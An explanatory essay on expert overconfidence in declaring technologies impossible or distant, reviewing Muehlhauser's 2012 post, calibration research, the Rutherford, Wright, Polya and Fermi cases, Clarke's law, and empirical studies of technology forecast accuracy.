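# Overconfident pessimism: experts who confidently declare technologies impossible

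## What did Muehlhauser argue in 2012?

Overconfident pessimism means being more certain than the evidence justifies that a technology will never arrive, or will not arrive soon. The term comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who published *Overconfident Pessimism* in November 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about errors of reasoning, how to correct them, and the future of AI. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that worked on the risks of machines more intelligent than people and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post is short and informal. Much of the reasoning is in the comments, where a reader's question led Muehlhauser to withdraw one of the post's main accusations.

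Muehlhauser knew the subject and had a stake in it. In a later report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had closely followed the small field of forecasting human-level AI since 2011. His institute, which prepares for such AI, also had an interest in the idea that experts place it too far off. But he was not arguing that AI was near. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, his 2013 essay *When Will AI Be Created?* argued for uncertainty because surveys are unreliable, hardware trends settle little when software is also needed, and software may advance in jumps.

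### Calibration, overconfidence and lower bounds

A forecaster is well calibrated if 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence come true, and likewise at other confidence levels. Most people are not well calibrated. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe experiments in which about 20% of the answers people marked as absolutely certain were wrong.

People do worse when they give ranges. A psychologist might ask someone for a range that they feel 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the answer less than half the time, according to Moore and Healy, who call this kind of overconfidence overprecision. Expertise does not obviously help. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at a Californian university about both the IT industry and the university. People centred their ranges closer to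 the truth on the subject they knew, but they also drew them narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

A lower bound is the earliest date at which a forecaster thinks a technology could plausibly arrive. Saying that a technology is "more than fifty years away" sets a lower bound. It is also a negative prediction, a forecast that something will not happen, or not before a stated date. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) define a prediction as anything that constrains what we expect of the future. By that definition, denying that a technology will arrive is as much a prediction as announcing that it will, and needs evidence too.

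### The charge of contradiction

Muehlhauser opens with three quotations. The mathematician George Polya thought that nobody could ever build a machine to draw probabilistic inferences. By Muehlhauser's count, this was 34 years before Judea Pearl's 1988 work brought such inferences into mainstream AI. The physicist Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from the atom was "talking moonshine". Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, that people would not fly for fifty years. Muehlhauser takes all three quotations at face value, which is not quite safe, but the main argument does not depend on them.

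Muehlhauser based his argument on conversations with leading scientists, especially computer scientists. They generally would not predict that any particular difficult technology was coming soon, and they agreed that the future is very hard to predict. Yet they said confidently that some particular technology was more than fifty years away. Muehlhauser argued that this was inconsistent, because someone who knows too little to predict that a technology will arrive soon also knows too little to rule it out, and ignorance should widen the range of plausible dates in both directions. The post includes no names, probabilities or count of the scientists, so readers have to take Muehlhauser's word for how common the pattern was and how firmly the scientists spoke.

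The charge covers only some technologies, which a footnote to the post identifies using a distinction from Armstrong and Sotala. Some progress is "grind", which comes steadily from known kinds of work. Project managers forecast it tolerably well, at least for projects they are not part of themselves, and even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, usually appear somewhere near the promised date. Other progress requires "insight", an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote. Forecasts of insight need much wider error bars. Armstrong and Sotala add that a forecast based on grind has value only if the forecaster can show that no insight is missing, a condition that people who like extrapolating trends tend to skip.

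The two categories are not always easy to tell apart. One commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* thought that nuclear fusion might be achieved through sustained work alone, so a long estimate could be honest project planning. Another suspected that the difficulty arises exactly when nobody yet knows the details.

### What the two claims imply in numbers

A toy calculation, which is not in the post, gives some idea of how strong the contradiction is. Suppose a technology has the same chance *p* of arriving each year, so that the chance it has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. If a scientist is 95% confident that it is more than fifty years away, then (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.95, which makes *p* about 0.1% a year. The median wait, after which the technology is as likely as not to have arrived, is then 50 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 675 years.

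| Confidence that the wait exceeds 50 years | Implied median wait | Implied chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 years | 13% |
| 60% | 68 years | 10% |
| 80% | 155 years | 4% |
| 90% | 329 years | 2% |
| 95% | about 675 years | 1% |

Few people who say a technology is "more than fifty years away" have seven centuries in mind. If they mean that fifty years is about the middle of the range, they should also accept a 13% chance that it arrives within ten years, which the phrase doesn't suggest in conversation.

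It therefore matters a lot how sure the scientists were. People often state ranges more firmly than they believe them. The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern describe a study in which researchers asked people for ten ranges at 90% confidence, then asked how many of the ten they thought were right. The average answer was six. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people want to be informative as well as correct, so they will say "5:30ish" when the range they could vouch for is five to eight. "At least fifty years", said over lunch, may be a guess of the same sort. At 60% confidence, it implies a median of 68 years and a one-in-ten chance within the decade, which is coherent but a much weaker claim than it sounds.

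The calculation also assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the obstacles. The best reply to Muehlhauser is that experts often do know about them. Suppose a technology needs four discoveries in strict order, each taking fifty years on average, with the same chance every year once its turn comes. The chance of completing all four within fifty years is about 2%. The date is still very uncertain, with the middle 80% of outcomes running from about 87 to 334 years. An expert in that position can be right to say that the technology won't arrive in the next fifty years while having no idea when it will.

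A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* illustrated this point with travel near the speed of light. Engineers know roughly how much energy it takes, and they know that every practical means of propulsion falls far short. Perpetual motion is an even easier case, since physics rules it out. The commenter asked how to recognise such problems. Muehlhauser said the question was important but outside the scope of the post, then sketched an answer. He suggested building a model with many parts, checking as many of them as possible against data, and trusting a negative forecast more if the model behind it has passed those checks. Another commenter proposed a rule of thumb from mathematics: a problem is probably far from being solved when much simpler neighbouring problems also look far from being solved. That commenter did not know how to apply the rule to AI.

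So the contradiction holds only if the forecaster lacks this sort of knowledge. The expert has to know that several obstacles must be overcome one after another, that none can be overcome quickly, and that there is no way around them. Armstrong and Sotala doubted that anyone knew this about AI. With the Riemann hypothesis, it was at least clear what remained to be proved, whereas nobody could list the insights that AI still needed, or rule out that several different insights would each be enough. Some of Muehlhauser's scientists may have had good grounds of this kind for their fifty years, but the post does not record whether he asked.

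### Why would careful people do this?

Muehlhauser tentatively offers three causes, without experiments to back them. He doubts that wishful or hostile thinking is always to blame, since Wilbur Wright hardly wanted flight to be far away. Wright was "zoomed in" on the difficulty, and because he saw no way to solve the problem, he concluded that it must be extremely hard. Muehlhauser quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, as saying that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a century away and when they were five years away. If that is right, the impression that a technology is remote is worthless as evidence. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had picked convenient cases, since in 1964 the moon landing looked a few years off and was. Muehlhauser added a note conceding that some advances are easier to foresee.

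Muehlhauser also suggests that scientific training can make denial feel rigorous, because it teaches people to doubt bold claims such as "AI will arrive soon". The claim "AI will not arrive soon" can be just as bold, but people accept it because it sounds like doubt. He also mentions what psychologists call near and far thinking. People picture distant things abstractly, and the reverse seems to hold too, so abstract and unfamiliar technologies such as fusion or AI feel remote in time.

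One commenter thought this explanation too complicated and suggested that the scientists are playing the role of a dutiful sceptic. On this view, a sceptic says that things are a long way off unless there is strong information to the contrary, because wrongly predicting that something will happen soon makes a person look like a mere enthusiast, while wrongly predicting that it won't does not hurt their reputation. "We know very little about the future" and "AI is fifty years off" both fit the role, so the scientist agrees to both without checking whether they are consistent.

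That is probably only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, there would be no miscalibrated belief to correct, and the useful step would be to penalize failed denials. But people in the experiments that Koriat and colleagues describe were willing to risk money on answers they were wrongly certain of, which is hard to explain as role-playing. Those people were experimental subjects answering questions, not scientists making forecasts with reputations to protect. Experts could easily be both role-playing and overconfident.

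### The correction

The post's argument does not fully support its title. A reader objected that Muehlhauser couldn't call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true, and he agreed. He had used "overconfident" in two senses. In everyday speech, overconfidence is more confidence than the evidence justifies. In psychology, it is an effect that researchers measure over many judgments by comparing stated confidence with the share that proved right. Muehlhauser had no such record for the scientists, so he withdrew the accusation, changed the text to say that they "might be" showing overconfident pessimism, and explained the change in a third footnote.

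Muehlhauser kept the charge of incoherence, which needs no track record because it concerns two claims that one person makes at the same time. This retreat is sensible, but it weakens the post's argument. The two claims can't both stand, but a scientist could consistently give up "the future is very hard to predict" and keep the fifty-year forecast. Showing that the forecast is the mistake would require knowing how such forecasts usually turn out, and three quoted forecasts chosen because they failed can't establish that.

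### The remedies

The advice in the post comes mostly from research on overconfidence in general. Its main recommendation is to "consider the opposite", which means asking why one's first judgment might be wrong. Muehlhauser quotes the psychologist Richard Larrick, who explains that first judgments draw on too narrow a sample of evidence and that the question widens it. But Schwarz (2007) warns that trying harder to do this may backfire. This could happen with technology if a physicist tries hard to think of a route to cheap fusion, finds none, and becomes more confident that it is impossible.

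A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested a more concrete variant, based on the "premortem", in which a team supposes that its project has already failed and asks why. A pessimist can instead suppose that it is twenty years from now and the technology exists, then ask how we got it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) gives the idea some support. Its three experiments tested whether explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not only the opposite one, leads people to consider several possibilities and so reduces bias. However, another commenter had tried looking back from an imagined future and reported that no new thoughts came.

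Estimating the low and high ends of a range separately is the remedy with the clearest numbers. Ranges that people give with 80% confidence contain the truth only 30% to 40% of the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that the figure rose to nearly 60% when people made the low and high estimates in separate stages, so that each needed its own reasons. Dorst and Mandelkern report a rise from 39% to 57%, and they think part of it comes from the question itself, because asking for a single range invites people to keep it narrow. Researchers whose results appear in *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, asked experts for a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess before asking how confident they were in the range. Ranges given with 80% confidence then contained the truth 68.1% of the time. For a technology, the method would mean asking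 what could make it arrive early, and settling on the early date before thinking about the late one.

In calibration training, a forecaster writes down predictions with a confidence for each, checks them when they fall due, and adjusts. Muehlhauser credits this kind of regular feedback for the accuracy of weather forecasters, and recommends PredictionBook, a website for recording predictions. To counter pessimism in particular, he advises recording many negative predictions, since people who record only their hopeful forecasts never find out how often their denials are wrong. He also links to lists of famous failed denials, though a commenter complained that these lists cite their sources badly and include remarks that may never have been forecasts.

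Forecasts about technology take decades to resolve, so calibration training has to use questions that resolve sooner. A commenter asked how anyone could know that this practice improves long-term forecasts. Muehlhauser replied that several studies show calibration carrying over from one subject to another, and that most people are so overconfident that almost any reduction should help, but that he knew of no study testing whether calibration carries over from short-term to long-term forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala similarly recommend practice on related tasks where feedback exists, but warn that expert performance drops steeply where feedback is missing or late. Another reader found that PredictionBook users were well calibrated overall, except when they gave a probability of 0% (the equivalent of "impossible") or 100%.

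## What did the quoted experts say, and how wrong were they?

Of the three quotations that open *Overconfident Pessimism*, only Wilbur Wright's is a clear case of the mistake the post describes, and we know of his remark from a speech he gave seven years after making it. Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, and Polya may not have been making a forecast. Yudkowsky later argued over a fourth case, the physicist Enrico Fermi's "ten per cent" of 1939, which may not have been an error.

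### Rutherford and "moonshine"

Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933 in Leicester, at the annual meeting of the British Association, and newspapers reported his remarks differently. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens quote the New York Times version in *Nuclear Fission* (1986). In that version, Rutherford said that anyone who thinks we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. The London Times left out that qualification. In its report, reproduced in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine. But the previous sentence was about protons, so a careful reader could still tell which process he meant.

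Later reports omitted this context. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, warned that such hopes were "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, carried a news cable stating without qualification that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The version Muehlhauser quotes is also unqualified.

With the limit in place, the remark is a true description of what physicists could do in 1933, not a forecast. Rutherford went further on another occasion that year. *Lord Rutherford of Nelson, His 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (Jarlskog, 2008) quotes a talk in which he said that we could not control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent, "and I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". That hedged negative prediction would have been a better example for Muehlhauser than the famous line.

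The case against getting energy from atoms with protons (the positively charged nuclei of hydrogen) rested on how rarely they hit. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, much more than the proton brought in, but nearly all the protons missed. In a 1936 lecture Rutherford estimated that about one in 100 million hit. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the experimenter puts in 100 million million electron volts for every 17 million released, a ratio of nearly six million to one. To break even, about one proton in seventeen would have to hit. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in California, told the press that this was "purely a matter of marksmanship", which was true but understated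 how much the hit rate had to improve.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, found a way round it by using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. According to *Anniversary*, an article from the American Nuclear Society (ANS), Szilard read the Times report on 12 September and had the idea the same day, although historians dispute the exact date. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains that neutrons set off nuclear reactions more easily because they carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. If no neutrons escaped, the eightieth doubling would split about 10^24 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Nobody would have to accelerate anything after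 the first neutron, so the energy needed for acceleration, which made the proton method impractical, would hardly matter. Europhysics News (2011) therefore considers Rutherford's remark true of a single reaction and false only for a chain reaction.

In 1933, however, nobody knew of an element that behaved this way. Szilard's 1934 patent application did not identify one, and the reactions it described in most detail, in beryllium and carbon, would not have worked. The missing evidence came in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant that uranium nuclei were splitting. The evidence available in 1933 supported Rutherford on protons but showed very little about neutrons either way, so it did not justify "not likely ever."

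Some of his contemporaries gave better answers with the same evidence. Badash and colleagues report that I. I. Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, and two American chemists agreed with Rutherford in the newspapers. H. H. Sheldon of New York University disagreed because he was unwilling to believe "that the end of discovery of new and fundamental principles" had come, which is roughly Muehlhauser's objection. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave the best answer. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said that it looked that way with charged particles, but that if anybody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons, "one is all set". Landau gave no date, but he named the obstacle and what would remove it. Niels Bohr, who knew as much about the nucleus as anyone, said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more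 remote the goal seemed.

Muehlhauser's post incorrectly dates the remark "18 years before the first nuclear reactor went online". *The atomic bomb* (2026) gives 2 December 1942 as the day the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Fermi's team built in Chicago, sustained a chain reaction. That was nine years after Rutherford's remark in Leicester. Eighteen years fits 1951, when a reactor first generated electricity. This is arguably the fairer milestone, since Rutherford was talking about a source of power, but it is not the one the post describes.

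### Was Rutherford hiding what he knew?

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford's moonshine remark was insincere. *Advent calendar #23* quotes Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock nuclear energy and that his public denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, the most famous example of expert pessimism is not evidence of how experts think.

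Some evidence supports this. In 1916, Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy of the atom until people had learned to live in peace, and *Atomic Anatomy*, in Science News, also describes him as fearing its early release. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that experiments on nuclear transformation might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey thought he meant it. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether this was a real intuition or small talk.

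The evidence against Jenkin seems stronger. Rutherford was just as dismissive in private. He told his friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, not to be alarmed about atomic disintegration, because on a planet this old it would have happened long ago if it were feasible. He added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights." That letter is about a runaway explosion, not a power station, so it doesn't settle everything. The 1936 lecture is stronger evidence. In it, he told a public audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy, which he probably would not have said if he were trying to conceal the neutron route. A reader of *Advent calendar #23* also doubted that a scientist of Rutherford's ambition would suppress a discovery for such reasons. The simpler reading is that he disliked excited newspaper stories, had a good argument against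 the method that inspired them, and sometimes claimed more than that argument supported.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wright's remark is the strongest candidate for a real failed forecast. In the summer of 1901 the brothers took a new glider to the dunes near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables of air pressure on wings. Twisting the wings to steer sometimes swung the glider the wrong way. Badly disappointed, the brothers went home early, and Wilbur made his remark to Orville then.

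Wright had learned that the accepted data or his use of them was wrong, and that he did not understand turning. He could not tell from this how long it would take to solve either problem. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings themselves, and in 1902 a glider with better wings and a movable rudder largely solved both problems. They made their first powered flights in December 1903. This fits well with Muehlhauser's diagnosis that Wright mistook his own ignorance of the problem for knowledge that it was hard.

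It is unclear how firmly Wright believed his prediction, and he may have been expressing frustration more than making a forecast. The quote comes from a speech he gave in France in 1908, when he was famous for flying and could joke about his "impotence as a prophet". Later biographies give the figure as a thousand years rather than fifty. He also didn't act as if he expected to wait fifty years, since he was building test equipment within months of the original remark.

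### Polya's machine

Muehlhauser altered the sentence he quotes from George Polya's 1954 book *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*. The quotation contrasts "[deductive]" conclusions with "[probabilistic]" inferences, but the bracketed words are Muehlhauser's. Polya contrasts "demonstrative" with "plausible" reasoning in the book.

Replacing "demonstrative" with "deductive" does no harm, but replacing "plausible" with "probabilistic" is more of a stretch. Polya used "plausible reasoning" to mean what mathematicians do before they have a proof. If a conjecture implies something surprising that turns out to be true, the conjecture becomes more credible. Polya thought probability theory could show whether credibility should rise or fall, but that the amount depended on the background of the person judging, and he was reluctant to put numbers on it. Judea Pearl's programs of the 1980s could calculate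 how evidence should change a set of probabilities, but people generally had to supply the structure of the problem, and often the starting numbers. Someone who held Polya's view could have said that people had done the plausible reasoning before the program ran.

So the "34 years" in the post is the time between Polya's claim and a result that answers only part of it. The claim has no date and reads like a philosophical thesis about what separates people from machines, but it counts as a forecast under Armstrong and Sotala's broad definition because "never" rules out a great deal. It was also wrong, since present-day AI systems weigh incomplete evidence and propose conjectures in the way he had in mind. Asking Polya for a wider range of dates, as one might ask an engineer, would not have addressed his mistake, because he thought he had found a difference in kind.

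### Fermi's ten per cent

In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard tried to interest Fermi in the danger of a chain reaction. By Szilard's account, Rabi passed the idea on to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which might make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The account appears in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which Yudkowsky quotes in a 2013 post, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*.

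Yudkowsky thought the figure far too low. He argued that existing physics made a chain reaction the expected outcome, and that it would be impossible only if some new fact ruled it out. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but nobody would have done so by 1939 even if one was possible, so the lack of a demonstration was little evidence against it. He suspected that Fermi was trying to sound soberly skeptical, and would have said one per cent if he had expected Rabi's reply.

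Commenters attacked the claim about physics. When Fermi spoke, they argued, nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium released neutrons, let alone enough of them soon enough for a chain reaction. One said that the stability of ordinary matter was some evidence against such reactions. Yudkowsky answered that anything able to explode by itself would have done so long ago, and that engineers would look for materials just short of that point. His argument works only if there are many materials to try. A critic pointed out that only three candidates occur naturally in any quantity, thorium-232, uranium-238 and uranium-235, and that only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction without help. Uranium-235 is scarce, and it survives only because its half-life is about 700 million years. The next longest-lived isotope that might work has a half-life a few hundred times shorter. Even plutonium, the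 other route to a bomb, came from reactors that ran on the uranium-235 in natural uranium.

Yudkowsky partly conceded in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, also from 2013. He accepted that every way of building the bomb may have depended on uranium-235, which would mean that nuclear weapons were very nearly impossible and that Fermi's estimate may have been justifiable. But he still couldn't see why Fermi said 10% rather than 2% or 50%.

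This concession may rest on the wrong fact, because by Szilard's account Fermi doubted whether fission released neutrons, not whether the Earth contained enough uranium-235. The scarcity of uranium-235 shows that the world came close to having no bomb, but it can't justify an estimate Fermi based on something else. The commenters defend him better when they point out that the number of neutrons was unknown and that success with one element was not independent of success with the next. One case is also limited evidence, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 10% chances sometimes come true. It is odd to group Fermi with people who said "never", because he gave a number and then helped to measure the neutrons.

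### The search for justifiable errors

A justifiable error, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a forecast that proved wrong although the evidence of its time favoured it. He asked readers for more examples that met two conditions. Given the knowledge of the day, the argument that the technology was possible had to be the weaker one, even after careful debate. The technology also had to arrive within about seventy years, since otherwise the pessimist was not really wrong. Apart from Fermi, he could think of only one famous example, Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was about sixty million years old, which was wrong because nobody yet knew about nuclear energy. He admitted that this was not quite a forecast about technology.

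Most of the answers were not about technology either. The best answer that was about technology concerned graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physicists had solid theoretical grounds for thinking that a two-dimensional crystal would be unstable and so could not exist, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one. Another commenter replied that the theory had been right, because a loose sheet of graphene does curl up and become useless. The commenter said the physicists had forgotten that one could lay the sheet on a backing or stretch it over a frame, and called this oversight "not justifiable at all".

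If the reply is right, the graphene case resembles Rutherford's. In both, a sound argument ruled out one way of doing something, and people remembered it as ruling out every way. This suggests that asking confident pessimists which methods their argument covers is more useful than asking how sure they are.

The commenters were more evenly divided over Auguste Comte's 1835 claim that we would never learn what the stars are made of. One called it a blunder. Another leaned towards calling it justifiable, because Anders Ångström only found in the 1850s that elements emit and absorb light at characteristic wavelengths, which astronomers now use to identify the elements in stars. On that view, Comte could not have foreseen the method, though he could still have avoided saying "never".

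### How far to trust lists of failed predictions

Muehlhauser replied to Yudkowsky's request with a list of AI quotations, while admitting that they were not quite what Yudkowsky had asked for. The list again included Polya, along with Satosi Watanabe (1974), Mortimer Taube (1960) and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965). Muehlhauser placed Watanabe's quotation a couple of decades before machine learning took off. He presented Taube as having denied that machines could play chess, not long before they began to beat amateurs and then experts. A commenter read the letter Muehlhauser had linked and found that Taube meant something else. Taube thought that playing chess includes having something like a human player's experience, such as seeing how the pieces relate to one another, and that machines can't have this experience, but he had not denied that they could choose good moves. The commenter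 thought this view badly mistaken, but no chess program could refute it by winning. Muehlhauser marked the entry as apparently wrong. Others argued at length over whether Taube, a pioneer of document indexing with a doctorate in philosophy, counted as an expert on the subject.

The Dreyfus entry has a similar weakness. Muehlhauser complains that Dreyfus mocked chess programs and compared AI to alchemy two years before a program called Mac Hack beat him. The loss was no doubt embarrassing, but Dreyfus was mocking the programs of 1965. Losing to one in 1967 shows how fast they improved, and doesn't show that he had said they wouldn't.

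People also misremember quotations, usually in ways that make a better story. In a recollection on Web of Stories, a physicist who knew Szilard says Rutherford called believers in nuclear energy "complete fools" and repeated the point for twenty minutes or more. None of the reports from 1933 describes anything like that. Yudkowsky wrote in his first 2013 post that Fermi, two years before building the Chicago pile, had also said nuclear energy was fifty years away. He noted that he only half remembered this, and he gave no source. He used both the Wright and Fermi examples again in a 2017 essay on AGI.

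Probably the best-known quote is "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers", which lists of such quotes credit to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943. Nobody has produced a record of him saying it. IBM traces the story to a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where Watson's son described a sales trip for a single new model, the 701. The company had expected five orders and got eighteen. A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* defended the idea in the quote, arguing that there wasn't much demand for computers as they existed in 1943.

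## Are experts wrong more often when they say "never" than when they say "soon"?

The best-known claim about expert pessimism is a law that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). It says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. Clarke drew the law from Rutherford's case. In the passage that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reproduces, he calls it a "fact of observation" and suggests that knowing too much about a subject can hamper the imagination. He was partly joking, since he thought physicists became elderly at thirty. Taken literally, though, the law means that most of the things eminent scientists have called impossible turn out to be possible.

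### Why a list of failures can't test the law

When somebody builds a technology, any scientist who called it impossible is proved wrong and any who called it possible is proved right. Until then both claims stay open, because somebody might still build it. The settled cases will therefore be almost entirely wrong denials and right affirmations, even if the scientists decided by tossing coins. Clarke's law describes the settled cases very well, but that isn't evidence that it is true of the rest.

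A denial such as "not within fifty years" can be checked once the date passes, but few people go back to check on something that didn't happen. This produces a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing the cases in a list for their outcome. The commenter who brought up the moon landing, which looked near when it was near, was complaining about this. A commenter on *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* went further and told readers to look through old journals for all the amazing breakthroughs that "did not pan out". Most proposed breakthroughs fail, often for reasons nobody foresaw, so a scientist without strong evidence either way is right to doubt each of them, and will sometimes doubt one that becomes famous.

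We can judge Muehlhauser's charge of incoherence without counting predictions, but Clarke's law is about how often denials fail, so testing it requires a count that includes the correct denials as well as the wrong ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that people propose 1,000 technologies, of which 200 eventually arrive. Experts say "no" to 60% of those that will arrive, which is 120, and to 90% of those that won't, which is 720. Of their 840 denials, 120 are wrong, so a "no" from these experts lowers the chance of arrival from 20% to about 14%. Their mistakes could fill a book, since they dismissed most of the technologies that arrived, yet six out of seven of their denials are right. They do worse when they say "yes", because only 80 of the 160 technologies they endorse arrive.

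Now suppose the experts are better and say "no" to only 10% of the technologies that arrive. They make 740 denials, of which 20 are wrong, and a "no" lowers a technology's chance of arriving to about 3%. Twenty errors are still enough to fill a list, and a reader couldn't tell from it which group of experts had made them.

Clarke's law could still hold where most proposals succeed. If 800 of the 1,000 technologies arrive, 73% of the first group's denials are wrong. Inventions that well-funded teams are already building might have roughly that 80% success rate. At a 20% success rate, however, most denials can be wrong only if experts reject future successes at more than four times the rate they reject failures, and then we should do the opposite of what they advise. Isaac Asimov made a related point in a joking 1977 corollary to the law, which SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* also covers.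 He wrote that if the public rallies fervently behind an idea that the elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right after all.

### What the counts found

Wise (1976) made the most direct comparison in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checking Americans' predictions from those fifty years against what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same and predictions of change did not differ significantly in accuracy. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it.

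This result fits poorly with Clarke's claim, because if affirmations were almost certainly right and denials very probably wrong, the gap should have been large. Experts also did about as well as everyone else, so there is no sign that their knowledge misled them. But Wise didn't test exactly what Clarke claimed, since expecting railways to stay dominant is not the same as calling aircraft impossible. And since most of the predictions failed, those that expected the status quo to continue can't have done very well either.

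Most later counts consist almost entirely of positive forecasts, so they measure only how often "soon" fails. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate the accuracy of these forecasts on a five-point scale. About 45% had an average rating high enough to count as accurate. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%.

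Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant something weaker. But he notes that they also gave odds of up to five to one in favour of innovations on a second, "less likely" list, so the hundred innovations on the first list must have seemed more than 83% likely to them. On that reading, they were more overconfident than untrained people answering general knowledge questions, who are right 70% to 80% of the time when they feel 90% sure. Muehlhauser had found a severe case of overconfident optimism, though he had named overconfident pessimism because he thought people discussed it less.

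A stricter approach scores the date as well as the event. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. Of the nine attributes tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a significant effect. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

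Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later ran a larger study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, covering population, the economy and energy as well as technology, and verified 435 of them. The success rate was about the same at every horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for eleven to twenty, and 37% beyond that. The 30% rule may have raised the rate for longer forecasts, since it allows a thirty-year forecast to be nine years off. The forecasting method still mattered. The table compares the five methods with enough forecasts, after Mullins removed a few extreme errors.

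| Method | Forecasts | Right event, roughly on time | Event had happened at all | Average timing of the events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 0.6 years later than forecast |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 0.4 years earlier |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 1.4 years earlier |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 0.8 years earlier |
| Expert judgement | 58 | 17% | 33% | 6.3 years earlier |

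The bottom row shows that events arrived six years sooner than the experts expected, but this is weaker evidence of expert pessimism than it looks. Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened, and two-thirds of the events the experts forecast had not, so the experts were too optimistic about most of what they forecast. Nearly all of these forecasts also come from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so they are limited evidence about experts in general. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were the best at predicting whether something would happen, though not when, but in Mullins's data they were the worst at predicting whether it would.

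The main finding, that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early, has the same restriction. It excludes forecasts of technologies that never arrived, so it doesn't show that optimism and pessimism balance.

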